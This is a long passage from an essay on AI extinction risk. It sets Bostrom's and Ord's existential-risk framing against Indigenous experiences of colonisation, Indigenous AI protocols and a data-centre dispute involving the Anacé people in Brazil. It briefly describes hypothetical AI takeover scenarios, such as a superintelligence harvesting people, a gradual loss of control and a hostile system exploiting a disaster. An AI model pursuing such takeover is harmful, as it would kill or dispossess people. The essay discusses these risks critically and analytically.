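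The reply is right about who would die. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, treats extinction as so extreme an outcome that its causes would have to be very rare in history or unprecedented. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill the rich and powerful as well as the poor.

The reply also shows the limits of some criticism of climate warnings. Hudson (2021), in *The End of the World, for Whom?*, writes as a Black member of the climate justice movement. He lists worlds that have already ended, from Columbus's landing to the Trail of Tears and Hiroshima, and says that some people, for whom "the world is already over", have very little to lose. He welcomes the end of a society built on such losses, because something fairer might replace it.

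Hudson can say this because he assumes that "Human society will persist". That assumption is probably safe for climate change, but extinction would make it false, and even people with very little would lose their lives and their children.

Peoples who have survived colonisation would also lose what they have worked to recover. The Menominee are restoring sturgeon to their waters, and Blanchard's father learned the Anishinaabe language in his sixties. Much of the value of these efforts depends on what later generations do with them. Human extinction would end that work and destroy peoples who survived removal and termination.

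A policy that lowers the risk of extinction for all of humanity can still take land or water from a particular people, as the Cold War dams did, and a sense of urgency makes such losses easier to excuse.

### When some people survive

Many disasters would kill most people but not everyone. Hanson's chapter, which is about wars, plagues and earthquakes rather than AI, offers a useful way to think about them. He compares two possibilities for what happens as a disaster becomes strong enough to kill most of the world's population.

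Call the total population T and the severity of the disaster S, measured in the number of deaths it would cause if the supply of people were unlimited. If everyone is equally vulnerable, the number of deaths, D, rises with S until it reaches T, and then nobody is left. If some people are better able to resist than others, Hanson uses a different formula:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Under this formula, the death toll approaches the total population as the disaster gets stronger, but never reaches it. The table shows a few cases.

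| Severity compared with population | Survivors if everyone is equally vulnerable | Survivors if vulnerability varies |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 67% |
| Equal | None | 50% |
| 9 times | None | 10% |
| 99 times | None | 1% |

In an illustration based roughly on the record of deaths in war, Hanson puts the yearly chance of an event that kills everybody at about one in a thousand if everyone is equally vulnerable, but less than one in three million if vulnerability varies. He stresses that no data exist for events this large, so these figures are guesses extrapolated from smaller ones.

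Differences between people help the species survive a catastrophe, but they also mean that some people are in more danger than others. Hanson suggests that these differences might include distance from the disaster, stockpiled wealth, intelligence, health and military strength. He notes that refuges to protect "social elites" in a nuclear war already exist. Distance and knowing how to live off the land might also protect some Indigenous communities. But distance can suddenly stop protecting people, as the Yanomami found when outsiders brought measles.

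How evenly an AI catastrophe would harm people depends on how it happened. If a superintelligence began using people's bodies as raw material, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a bunker would probably protect its owner only briefly. A pandemic designed with AI, or a war fought with AI weapons, would be more likely to spare people with money, good medical care or a remote home. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be more unequal still. If AI systems outbid people for land and energy, shareholders in AI companies could still afford both long after people who live on wages had run out of money.

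The reply that extinction kills everyone applies only to the worst AI catastrophes. Others would leave survivors, and who died would vary from case to case.

### The gamble and the people who take it

Even for extinction, the reply doesn't address who causes the risk, who gains from it and who decides to take it. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, the low end of Hubinger's estimate. The founder of an AI company and a child in a Yanomami village both face that 10% risk. In the other 90% of cases, the founder may become extraordinarily rich. The child might get better medicine, or might live beside a mine that supplies metal for computers. An economist would call the child's share of the risk an external cost, because the founder can impose it without paying for it or asking permission.

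People who build AI can answer that new cures and cheaper goods would eventually reach everyone. Some probably would, and stopping AI altogether would harm people who need the cures. But the builders would still be deciding, on behalf of people who will never meet them, how much risk of death the cures are worth.

Hudson complains that a few white men from a few white nations made nearly all the decisions that led to the climate crisis. He tells readers who find themselves among powerful decision-makers to ask who is missing. The same question applies to AI, where company leaders, their investors and a few governments make most of the decisions.

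Some of that power comes from deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp observe that the most popular definitions of existential risk are still Bostrom's early ones, or more abstract versions of them that use expected value. They call Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian" because those definitions measure a catastrophe against a hoped-for future of advanced technology. Someone who doesn't share that hope can dread extinction as much as Bostrom does, but might rank the other outcomes very differently. At present, few people would ask them for that ranking.

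This complaint is stronger because extinction kills everyone. People who may die because of a decision normally have some claim to be heard about it, and here that means everybody. That claim can't mean that eight billion people vote on every new model, or that each people has a veto. The people who are now excluded also wouldn't all ask for the same thing, since Indigenous writers already disagree about whether to use AI at all.

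The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples offers a partial template. It says states should consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. This would clearly cover a data centre on a reservation, but probably not an AI model that a company trains a thousand miles away, even if the model might kill everyone on the reservation.

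## How existential-risk writers have treated the destruction of peoples

Anyone who defines existential risk has to decide how to classify disasters that destroyed whole peoples but did not wipe out humanity. Much of the argument about how the field made that decision goes back to one paragraph Nick Bostrom published in 2002.

### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom argued that people have learned by trial and error to cope with familiar dangers, but not with existential ones. His examples of familiar dangers include hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, the industrial disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, earthquakes, droughts, both world wars, and epidemics of influenza, smallpox, plague and AIDS. He acknowledged that such events are tragic for their immediate victims, but wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great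 sea of life". In his view, they had made little difference to how much happiness and suffering there has been overall, and had not settled the fate of the species.

Bostrom's list includes smallpox, which killed perhaps a third or more of Mexico's people in 1520, but not colonisation. He was only giving examples, so the omission proves little, though a reader from a colonised nation may notice that he mentions hostile tribes but no empires.

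Bostrom mentions earlier in the paper that several nations were annihilated. He also writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but might be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. He adds that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. He therefore accepts that some peoples came to an end, but denies that this changed much for humanity as a whole.

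### How the loss of a people comes to look small

The claim that the great disasters of the past did not settle the fate of the species is true if "fate" means survival, but it is more doubtful on longtermists' own account of AI. Many of them fear that the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, could fix the world's values for ages. The companies closest to building one are in the United States, a country that exists because settlers took the land. If those companies do shape the far future, the conquest of the Americas will have helped settle the fate of the species.

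Whether past disasters changed the total amount of suffering or happiness depends on what one compares them with. Koch and colleagues estimated that the population of the Americas fell by 54.5 million in the century after 1492. The table compares that loss with four larger groups. The third figure is a round number from the dedication of *The Precipice*, and the last is Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live on Earth over the next billion years.

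| Compared with | Number of people | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The population of the Americas in 1492 | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Everyone alive at the time | About half a billion | About 10% |
| Everyone who lived before the present generation | 100 billion | 0.05% |
| People who could live in the next billion years | 10^16 | 0.0000005% |

The loss looks like a ripple only in the last two rows. For a nation that disappeared altogether, the share was 100%.

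Even the first row is only a count of individuals, and a people is more than the number of its members. Longtermists sometimes ask readers to picture the world 500 years after a nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity, when the survivors' descendants might again fill it with music and jokes. The Americas, five centuries after Columbus, fit that picture quite well. They have about a billion inhabitants, but most do not belong to the peoples who lived there in 1492.

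Cremer and Kemp describe total utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should maximise the sum of well-being in the universe. It treats people as "containers" of value, so it matters that somebody is well off, but not who. If one population dies and another grows up in its place, the total can return to its old level and keep rising, which looks like a recovery. Settler colonialism also replaces one people with another, and a measure that cannot distinguish recovery from replacement leaves out most of what the Potawatomi or the Menominee lost.

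Bostrom's account of learning by trial and error has the same limitation. Humanity learned to live with epidemics and invasions because some people always survived to learn from them. A nation that died out in its first encounter with settlers and smallpox had no such chance.

### Torres's attack

Émile Torres, a philosopher who had briefly been a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used Bostrom's phrase in the title of a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* Torres fears that people who give the far future overwhelming importance may one day use that view to justify atrocities.

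Torres's 2021 essay in *Current Affairs*, "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'", explains how that could happen. Torres uses a version of Bostrom's calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which assumes that only 10^14 people are still to come. On that assumption, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves a million lives on average. Torres imagines the two philosophers facing two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes this tiny cut in risk. By their reasoning the buttons are equally good, and with a larger estimate of the future population, the second would be worth the lives of billions. Torres concludes that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities" and give themselves an excuse to dismiss similar ones in future.

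The ripples passage alone does not support the second part of this conclusion. Someone can consider a past genocide less bad than human extinction and still believe that committing genocide is always wrong. To justify an atrocity, they must also believe that it is right to do whatever raises the expected total value, and many longtermists reject that. Whyte's history suggests, however, that governments don't need such a theory. The officials who flooded Seneca and Lakota land only had to believe that the danger was urgent and the loss comparatively small.

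Torres's main examples of trivialised disasters are the world wars and the Holocaust. Torres brings up colonialism in response to Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation argues that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Beckstead reasons that workers in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving them has larger "ripple effects" on the future. Torres replies that many countries are poor because of colonialism.

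This objection is closer to the concerns of Indigenous writers than the one about ripples. If settlers take a people's land and wealth, and a philosopher later ranks lives by their economic effects, the theft lowers that people's rank. Beckstead's defenders reply that he was exploring an argument, not proposing a policy, and that he gave money to fight global poverty while living on a graduate student's income. They also say that other things are not equal, because a donation goes much further in a poor country. These are good answers to the suggestion that Beckstead was callous, but they don't address the problem with his measure.

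### What longtermists replied

Haydn Belfield (2021), who worked at the same Cambridge centre, answered Torres's book in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. He conceded that "many of the criticisms of Bostrom strike true" but argued that they do not apply to later versions of the theory, especially Toby Ord's.

On Belfield's account, the case for longtermism no longer depends on counting simulated people or settling the galaxy, because there could be trillions of future people even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. Nor does it depend on minute probabilities, since Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies might cut that by 1% to 10%. Ord also leaves the choice of future open by proposing a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it wants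 before doing anything irreversible. If people then decided never to leave Earth or change their bodies, that would be one way of using humanity's potential.

Belfield also rejects the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom explored. He argues that the main dangers so far, including nuclear weapons and climate change, have come from armed forces and large companies, so prevention should focus on them rather than on private citizens. Indigenous authors such as Sangma, who fear what states do with surveillance, would probably welcome this part of his reply most.

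Belfield answers the charge that longtermism supports white supremacy by arguing that longtermism speaks for people without a voice. Future generations cannot vote or resist, and he compares living people's exploitation of them to colonialism. Ord likewise writes in *The Precipice* that future people may be even more powerless to protect themselves than "the dispossessed of our own time". Both are right that future people cannot defend themselves, but this also means that future people cannot contradict those who claim to represent them, whereas a Garo or Māori writer can tell a philosopher that he has misunderstood what her people want.

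Belfield does not discuss the ripples passage, although the book he was answering is named after it. His revisions remove some strange assumptions from longtermism, but even with a modest estimate of future lives, the destruction of a single people still does not count as an existential risk.

Other defenders accused Torres of quoting selectively from a later essay, in which Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, where Bostrom suggests that perhaps people should regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. The defenders add that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not mean approving of murder. That is a fair answer to anyone who says longtermists don't care about lesser disasters. Whyte and Dillon object instead that the usual way of speaking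 about the end of the world leaves out the worlds that have already ended.

Both sides also cited Indigenous people in support of their views. One defender listed the constitution of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, among early examples of concern for future generations. Torres replied that the Haudenosaunee nations would have laughed at worrying about 10^58 simulated people who might never exist. Torres may well be right, but neither writer quoted a Haudenosaunee person on this.

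Some longtermists conceded more. One wrote that it should worry people when a largely white, Western and male group discusses how to fix everything, and that some longtermist proposals could make inequality worse. This writer borrowed the rationalist community's saying that its members have "noticed the skulls", meaning that they know what earlier movements did wrong and intend to avoid it. The image is unfortunate here because it treats the dead as a warning to later travellers.

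In a comment below Belfield's post, a co-director of the Cambridge centre called the accusation of white supremacy extremely serious and harmful, and said it was violently upsetting to them as a person from Ireland, a country that colonialism had deeply harmed. The co-director acknowledged that the study of existential risk began at elite British universities and in a few American communities, but said it should not stay there, because a group with such a narrow background would probably miss important values and other people would have little reason to accept its plans.

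### What Ord infers from the epidemics after 1492

Ord gives the American epidemics more attention than Bostrom did. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he lists them among the three deadliest pandemics in history, with the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. He says they may have killed up to 90% of the people in the Americas and up to about a tenth of the world's population. He warns that nobody knows how many people lived there beforehand, and that war and colonial occupation make it hard to say how many died of disease.

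In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes Ord's conclusions about such events from *The Precipice*. Thorstad reports that Ord reviews four cases: the Plague of Justinian, the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of diseases, crops, animals and people across the Atlantic after 1492. Ord judges that even these "fall short of being a threat to humanity's longterm potential". The great bubonic plagues killed between a quarter and half of the people in the affected regions, but civilisation there faltered and then recovered. Ord infers that humanity would probably get through a future disaster with similar death rates, even a worldwide one.

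Ord's evidence of recovery comes from the plagues, not from the Americas, where the death rate may have been about twice as high. Several American societies did not recover as medieval Europe did. The Aztec and Inca states fell, and foreigners took over their territory. Ord limits his inference to death rates like those of the plagues, and within that limit it is sound. But the Americas, the worst case on his list, offer much less reassurance than the others.

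The American case may tell us little about pandemics in general. Europe had no invaders waiting to exploit the Black Death, and after a worldwide pandemic there would be no conquerors from elsewhere. Without the Spaniards, Mexico might have recovered too. This is a good reason not to count the Americas against Ord's conclusion about pandemics. It is also a reason to take them more seriously when thinking about AI, since a hostile system, or a government that controlled one, could exploit a disaster as those invaders did and prevent the survivors from rebuilding on their own terms.

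Thorstad thinks Ord greatly exaggerates the danger from disease. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Thorstad says Ord gives no real argument for the first figure and not enough for the second. Yet he agrees with Ord that past pandemics show "surprising resilience". Both writers measure resilience by what happened to human civilisation as a whole, rather than to each of the civilisations involved.

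Ord's other main argument uses the length of human history. Homo sapiens has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. In this calculation the sixteenth century is one of the 2,000 that humanity survived. That is the right way to count when estimating the risk that nature will wipe out the species. But peoples disappeared during those same centuries, so humanity's survival can't be used to estimate how safe any particular people is.

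In the interview, Ord explains the risk from AI by comparing humans with other animals. He says humans control their own future, as blackbirds and orangutans do not, because of their intelligence and their ability to work together. He puts the chance of creating something more intelligent than humans this century at about 50%, and the chance of then losing control of the future at 20%, which gives an overall risk of 10%. A colonised people would be a closer comparison in one respect, because its members, unlike orangutans, can remember governing themselves and can argue about how to do so again.

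### Whose idea of a good future

Some people inside the field were also critical. Cremer and Kemp worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. One of their examples shows the consequences of measuring catastrophe, as Bostrom does, against a hoped-for future of advanced technology.

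If people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's definition would put that outcome in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find that hard to accept.

The example has a sharper edge when applied to colonial history. If all of humanity lived for ever by something like the Anishinaabe seasonal round, Bostrom's definition would class it as a global catastrophe. When the United States put an end to that way of life around Lake Michigan, the same scheme classed the loss as merely local. (Lewis and other Indigenous authors would rightly object to any suggestion that their peoples never change or invent anything.)

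It is less clear whether Ord's definition has the same fault. Cremer and Kemp regard it as a less technical version of Bostrom's. Belfield thinks the Long Reflection makes a crucial difference, because humanity could then choose a simple life without having failed. Ord's wording does allow this, as Belfield says, but humanity would still have to choose as one body. Peoples whom settler majorities have outvoted for two centuries have reason to ask how their votes would be counted.

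Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, as evidence that the field's outlook is unusual. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hope to improve human beings through technology, found that 90% were men and their median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they argue that researchers who speak for humanity and increasingly advise governments should not rely on one unusual view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

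They propose separating two jobs that Bostrom combined. Some researchers would study how extinction or a global catastrophe could happen. A much wider range of people would help judge which futures are good or bad, through surveys and organised public deliberation.

This would give Indigenous peoples more say over what counts as a good future. It would not by itself make the end of a people part of what the field studies, because such an end is neither human extinction nor a global catastrophe. Researchers would also have to study disasters that destroy a single group, and ask what those disasters have in common with the ones they fear.

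### "Already ended their world"

In March 2024 the Cambridge centre published a statement (CSER, 2024) that comes closer to the language of Indigenous writers than anything else in the field. Its 27 signatories include Ord, Belfield, Kemp, the astronomer Martin Rees, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the field's work. They signed as individuals rather than for their organisations.

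The signatories begin with their predecessors' mistakes. Eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and others warned that humanity was degenerating. The campaigns that followed did "tremendous harm" to people whom experts thought unfit to decide whether to have children. The signatories conclude that everyone must have a say in how society responds to a threat. They write that people harmed by earlier misguided efforts have "special expertise" and are among those with the most at stake. Whyte similarly says that communities the government has already resettled know how such schemes go wrong.

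Near the end they write that for many people who once lived with dignity, recent disasters "have already ended their world". They thus grant that a world can end while humanity continues, which is very different from calling such disasters "mere ripples".

But the signatories write of "recent" crises, and they mention neither colonisation nor Indigenous peoples. They do not propose changing the definition of existential risk. They argue that because some people's worlds have already ended, we should fight injustice now, which they say makes everyone more resilient and humanity worth defending. Ord could sign this without revising *The Precipice*, where he sets aside "new dark ages" as terrible but outside his subject.

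### A claim without a direct reply

In the passages where they define existential risk and draw lessons from past disasters, neither Bostrom nor Ord considers the idea that colonised peoples live after an apocalypse. Bostrom, writing in 2002, could not have responded to Dillon's 2012 anthology or Whyte's 2018 essay, but Ord could have in 2020. Belfield's post does not mention Indigenous peoples.

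This isn't evidence of contempt. Whyte was writing about climate change and science fiction, and philosophers often miss relevant work in other disciplines. Torres, who was looking for reasons to criticise longtermism, also chose European examples.

Writers on AI takeover have used colonial history more, but for other purposes. Kokotajlo used it to study how a small force can defeat a large one, and Yudkowsky and Soares used the Aztecs to illustrate technological surprise. Hanson did answer his critics directly, but they had accused him of planning to enslave people, so the argument was not about whether their worlds had already ended.

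Bostrom already calls the annihilation of a people terminal, so he could agree that those worlds ended and still keep a separate term for a disaster that leaves no survivors anywhere. He would have to take back the suggestion that nobody has experience worth consulting, at least for catastrophes that leave people alive under someone else's control. The Cambridge statement already says that people harmed by past mistakes have special expertise. It does not say who should consult them, or what would happen if their advice were to stop.

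## Whether human survival is enough

Few people who warn about AI would say that survival is all they want, and both Ord and Bostrom define existential catastrophe to include more than extinction. But public warnings are simpler. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction, and much of the debate since then has been about whether people will survive and stay in control of AI. Readers could easily conclude that the arrival of advanced AI will have gone well if people do both.

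A standard that requires only that humanity survive and humans stay in control is too weak. Both conditions held in the nineteenth century, when the Potawatomi lost their homeland.

### Three outcomes

Suppose that advanced AI arrives and one of three things happens.

- In outcome A, everyone dies.
- In outcome B, nine in ten members of every people die, and the rest rebuild.
- In outcome C, everyone lives and humans control AI, but several peoples lose their land, language and self-government for good.

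| Outcome | Does humanity survive? | Does it keep its long-term potential? | Does every people keep its world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | Probably, if rebuilding succeeds | No, at least for the smallest peoples |
| C | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | No, for several peoples |

If only the survival of the species matters, B and C are equally good, even though B kills more than seven billion people. Almost nobody believes they are equally good, so anyone who judges outcomes by survival presumably wants to count deaths too. C is a perfect outcome by those two measures.

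Judging by humanity's long-term potential hardly changes this. A longtermist would worry that the survivors in B might never rebuild, but would find little wrong with C, because the peoples who lose their worlds are a small part of humanity and a tiny part of everyone who might ever live. A longtermist could still object that whoever controls AI in C has bad values and may impose them for a very long time. That is a good objection, but it makes those peoples' loss matter mainly as a warning sign for everyone else.

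A rule against ending any people's world does identify what is wrong with C. It also shows that the same death rate can affect small and large peoples differently. In B, a people of ten million would have a million survivors, while a people of 500 would have 50, fewer than the hundred or so that Hanson thought a group of survivors would need. Those 50 might have to join their neighbours, and their language and government could disappear within a generation or two.

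But all three outcomes break the rule, so the rule can't rank them. A is clearly worse than C, because A ends every people's world, including the ones that C ends. Choosing between B and C is harder for a member of a small people. The Jemez lost most of their population and are still in New Mexico, while termination could have ended the Menominee nation without a massacre. Someone might reasonably think that losing their nation would be worse for their own people than losing most of its population, and still choose C because B kills billions of others.

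In Outcome C, some humans control AI, but the peoples who lose their self-government don't. They have permanently lost control of their future, which is what people who warn about AI fear will happen to humanity as a whole. It may matter little to these peoples whether they are ruled by AI or by other people who use it.

### Control without a purpose

Most of humanity escapes the losses in outcome C, but the editors of The Point describe a loss that could affect everybody, even while people remained alive and nominally in charge. They fear that modern ideas could lose their use, as counting coups did for the Crow.

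They expect authenticity, expertise and deliberation to suffer, as well as merit. They think AI's keenest users care only whether an output "works", be it computer code, a college essay, a military target or a love letter. A language model could read all of a couple's letters and write a new one for one of them to send. If people could no longer explain why it matters who wrote the letter, they would have lost part of their idea of romantic love. Parents who no longer made any effort themselves would find it hard to demand it from their children. Doing your own work might become a hobby, like using a typewriter.

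This could happen, but the Crow example supports it less than it seems. The United States forced the change on the Crow, while nobody forces couples to use chatbots, though refusing may get harder as more people use them. People can also keep admiring a skill after they no longer need it. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still admire human champions, partly because tournaments try to catch cheats. The chess example supports the editors' remedy of protecting places where people can read, write and argue without AI.

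Their worry about deliberation is the most relevant to how to judge success. If officials approve whatever a system recommends because they no longer see what their own judgement would add, humans have only formal control of AI. Anyone who makes human control a condition of success needs to explain what exercising it would involve.

The editors also write that an outsider could see the end of the old Crow way of life as one of the losses that progress requires, though they call this view disputable. They think AI could be worse, because some technology founders treat humanity itself as "the primitive tribe that must be sacrificed". But someone could defend outcome C in the same way, by arguing that everybody else's gains justify the loss of several peoples.

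### Machines as relatives

Some Indigenous authors think that even a good future for all human beings is too narrow a goal. Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) wrote *Making Kin with the Machines* in reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, that approved of designing AI for human well-being. They object that this keeps humans at the centre. They would rather give AI a place in a "circle of relationships" that already includes animals, plants, wind and stones, so that people don't treat machines as mere tools or slaves. The four authors stress that they do not speak for their communities.

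The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista bases the proposal on *pono*, which means what is right, balanced and beneficial. Arista thinks developers upset that balance when they treat AI as a tool or slave that increases their own wealth and *mana*, or power. Suzanne Kite describes the Lakota *huŋká* ceremony for making relatives, in which anyone who wants the relationship must provide feasts and presents. Kite points out that AI hardware comes from the earth, so people who form a relationship with AI also form one with the mines.

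Archer Pechawis, a Cree performance artist, raised the idea of accepting AI as a relative at a dinner party in early 2018. Most of the guests were Native, from several nations, and most opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology. The Cree language keeper Keith Goulet was more receptive and immediately began working out how to address an AI. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. But Goulet added that he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild. So accepting a machine as a relative need not mean valuing it as highly as a person.

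Pechawis feared "anonymous hyper-intelligences" that work for governments and corporations, follow the values that led to the genocide of Indigenous peoples, and answer to the public even less than their makers do. This is close to outcome C. He was not worried that a rogue machine would destroy humanity. He suggested, as one remedy, that Indigenous people build their own AI, but noted that they make up only about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of the US population, so they could build only a tiny fraction of the world's systems.

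He therefore also hopes that advanced AI systems will learn Indigenous languages and, through them, Indigenous ways of thinking. That is a lot to expect from learning a language, since many missionaries learned Indigenous languages and used them to persuade people to give up their own beliefs.

### Guidelines and control over data

The essay was one starting point for two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. Thirty-five people from Aotearoa, Australia, North America and the Pacific took part, most of them Indigenous. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) collects their essays, stories, artworks and prototypes, and sets out seven guidelines for people who build AI with Indigenous communities.

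Under the guidelines, developers should design each system with a specific community and make it accountable to that community first. Lewis's reason, which he gave on The Good Robot, is that technology built for hundreds of millions of users tends to override what matters to people in one place. Developers should also consider how humans and non-humans depend on one another, and recognise that their assumptions come from their own culture. They should base rules for AI on Indigenous protocols and try to do no harm at any stage, from extracting raw materials to returning them to the earth.

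The remaining guideline is to respect data sovereignty, which conflicts with the common view that companies may train AI on anything people can read online. David Gaertner, who teaches at the University of British Columbia's Institute for Critical Indigenous Studies, objects to that view in *Indigenous data stewardship stands against extractivist AI*, an interview with Bhattacharjee. He says AI turns knowledge into a commodity without consent, recognition or compensation, and warns that well-meant "openness" can reinforce colonial patterns. A people that puts a dictionary online to save its language may also be giving free material to companies it would never have chosen to help.

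Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has shown that control over data can work in practice. It gathered hundreds of hours of recordings of Māori speakers, used them to build its own speech recognition system, and refused to hand them to outside companies. It now helps host part of Abundant Intelligences, a 2023–2029 research programme that Lewis and Whaanga direct. Lewis and colleagues list 48 researchers and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organisations.

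The position paper explains why its contributors want Indigenous people to help build AI. They write that most statements on AI ethics consider cultural values only after "supposedly universal values", and that outsiders have often used such ethics to push Indigenous values aside. If Indigenous people don't take part, they expect "to have our worlds designed for us".

Their guidelines address outcome C much better than outcome A. The workshop notes mention "AI Safety", but describe it as a "responsibility to put things back", which nobody could do after an extinction. Even a people with complete control over its own data could lose its land, or its members' lives, to a system that a company trained on everyone else's data.

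### Consent and a data centre in Brazil

The companies that build AI also need land, water and electricity, and Indigenous peoples can appeal to the United Nations declaration's standard of free, prior and informed consent when projects to supply these affect them. "Free" means nobody pressures or threatens them, "prior" means they decide before a project goes ahead, and "informed" means they know what it involves and what it might do to them. The declaration applies the same principle to laws and administrative measures that may affect them, which could include laws on AI. But the declaration is not a binding treaty, and governments dispute whether it gives Indigenous peoples a veto.

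A dispute in north-eastern Brazil shows how little protection this can give in practice. Levi (2026), in *Povo Anacé denuncia violações de direitos com instalação de data center*, reports that the Anacé people traditionally occupy areas of two municipalities near Fortaleza. The company Omnia and a renewable energy firm are building a data centre for TikTok in the industrial port of Pecém. Monteiro (2026), in *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*, puts the planned investment at about 200 billion reais by 2035.

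In late August 2025 the Anacé made a formal complaint and demanded that the authorities suspend the environmental permit process, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2025) records. Nearly a year later, Brazil's National Human Rights Council sent a mission that heard from several Anacé communities, according to Brasil de Fato's *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais* (2026).

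On 10 September 2026 federal prosecutors announced a lawsuit, which the federal public defenders also signed. Monteiro reports that they want to keep the data centre from operating until the Anacé have been consulted and a full environmental impact study has been carried out. They also want its noise monitored, along with its effects on water, the electricity system and other nearby communities. Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026) reports that construction was continuing and that Omnia expected no delay. Levi reports that another project has since been announced for one of the two municipalities.

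Brazil has ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a binding treaty that requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may directly affect them. If the prosecutors are right, nobody consulted the Anacé properly. The court can still order a consultation, but it would no longer be "prior", because construction has already begun. The project's financing was delayed in December, but this followed American restrictions on chips, as Ximenes (2026) reported in *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa após restrição*.

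One data centre does not end a people's world, and nobody seems to have justified this one as a way to prevent extinction. But many ordinary projects like it, each with its own permit and investors, could together bring about outcome C.

Other peoples have chosen differently, and a right to consent includes the right to say yes. Gabay (2026) reports in *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* that Indigenous leaders have warned the United Nations about data centres, while some communities welcome them for economic reasons. In the United States, some tribes reject data centres, some embrace them and others have imposed moratoria while they study the question, according to Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026). The Northern Cheyenne council voted to ban them. Ironcloud (2026) reports in *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable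 harm,” Native activist says* that the Crow, whose past The Point's editors use as a warning about AI, had not taken a position by late October.

### Four ways to respond

If the danger of extinction from AI is real, no longer warning about it would deprive everyone of information they need. People cannot give informed consent to advanced AI without knowing that some of its makers think it could kill them. Ending the warnings would give governments and companies one less emergency with which to excuse taking land or ignoring objections. But it would not do much to protect land, since investors at Pecém had enough reason to build without any talk of extinction.

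A smaller change would be to keep the warning but stop calling the danger unprecedented. This would sacrifice little and encourage people to learn from communities that have already lost control of their future. The best objection is that people who hear that the world has ended before may assume they would survive this ending too, when extinction would leave no survivors. Speakers can avoid this problem by saying that extinction would be new, although people have lost control to a stronger power before. Even so, better wording alone would do nothing to prevent outcome C.

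If success also required protecting peoples, C would count as a failure instead of a success. This standard could protect a people's land, data and power to refuse without requiring that every custom be preserved.

Protecting a people can conflict with preventing extinction. Suppose that governments agree to limit the training of dangerous AI, and that enforcing the limit requires a monitoring station on the land of a people who refuse to have it. If their refusal is final, they could put everyone in danger, including every other Indigenous people. If governments can overrule them in an emergency, officials will be tempted to declare emergencies, as they did when they built the Cold War dams.

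No rule removes this conflict completely, but the law could at least require a government to prove to an independent court that the danger is real and that no other site would do. Most projects would fail that test. TikTok, for example, could put its data centre somewhere else. The law could also require the government to pay for the land and give it back afterwards.

Many people who fear extinction would prefer to secure survival first and settle everything else later. Ord's Long Reflection is a careful version of this idea. The argument for it is strong, because people can return land, revive languages and restore governments only if they are alive, and outcome A would rule out all of that forever. The main objection is that some peoples have already waited a very long time for these things.

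### Who has been told "later"

In the 1930s the Bonneville Dam on the Columbia River flooded many fishing places that Native nations had a treaty right to use. In 1939 the United States agreed to provide about 400 acres of new sites, but decades later it had provided only about 40. By then it had also built the dam at The Dalles, which flooded Celilo Falls. Congress passed a law to supply more sites in 1988, after many of the people who had heard the original promise had died.

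Whole countries have also been judged unable to govern themselves. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed Germany's former colonies under the control of other states. Its Covenant described their inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". New Zealand governed Western Samoa on that basis. When Samoans demonstrated for self-government in 1929, New Zealand police opened fire and killed several. Samoa became independent in 1962.

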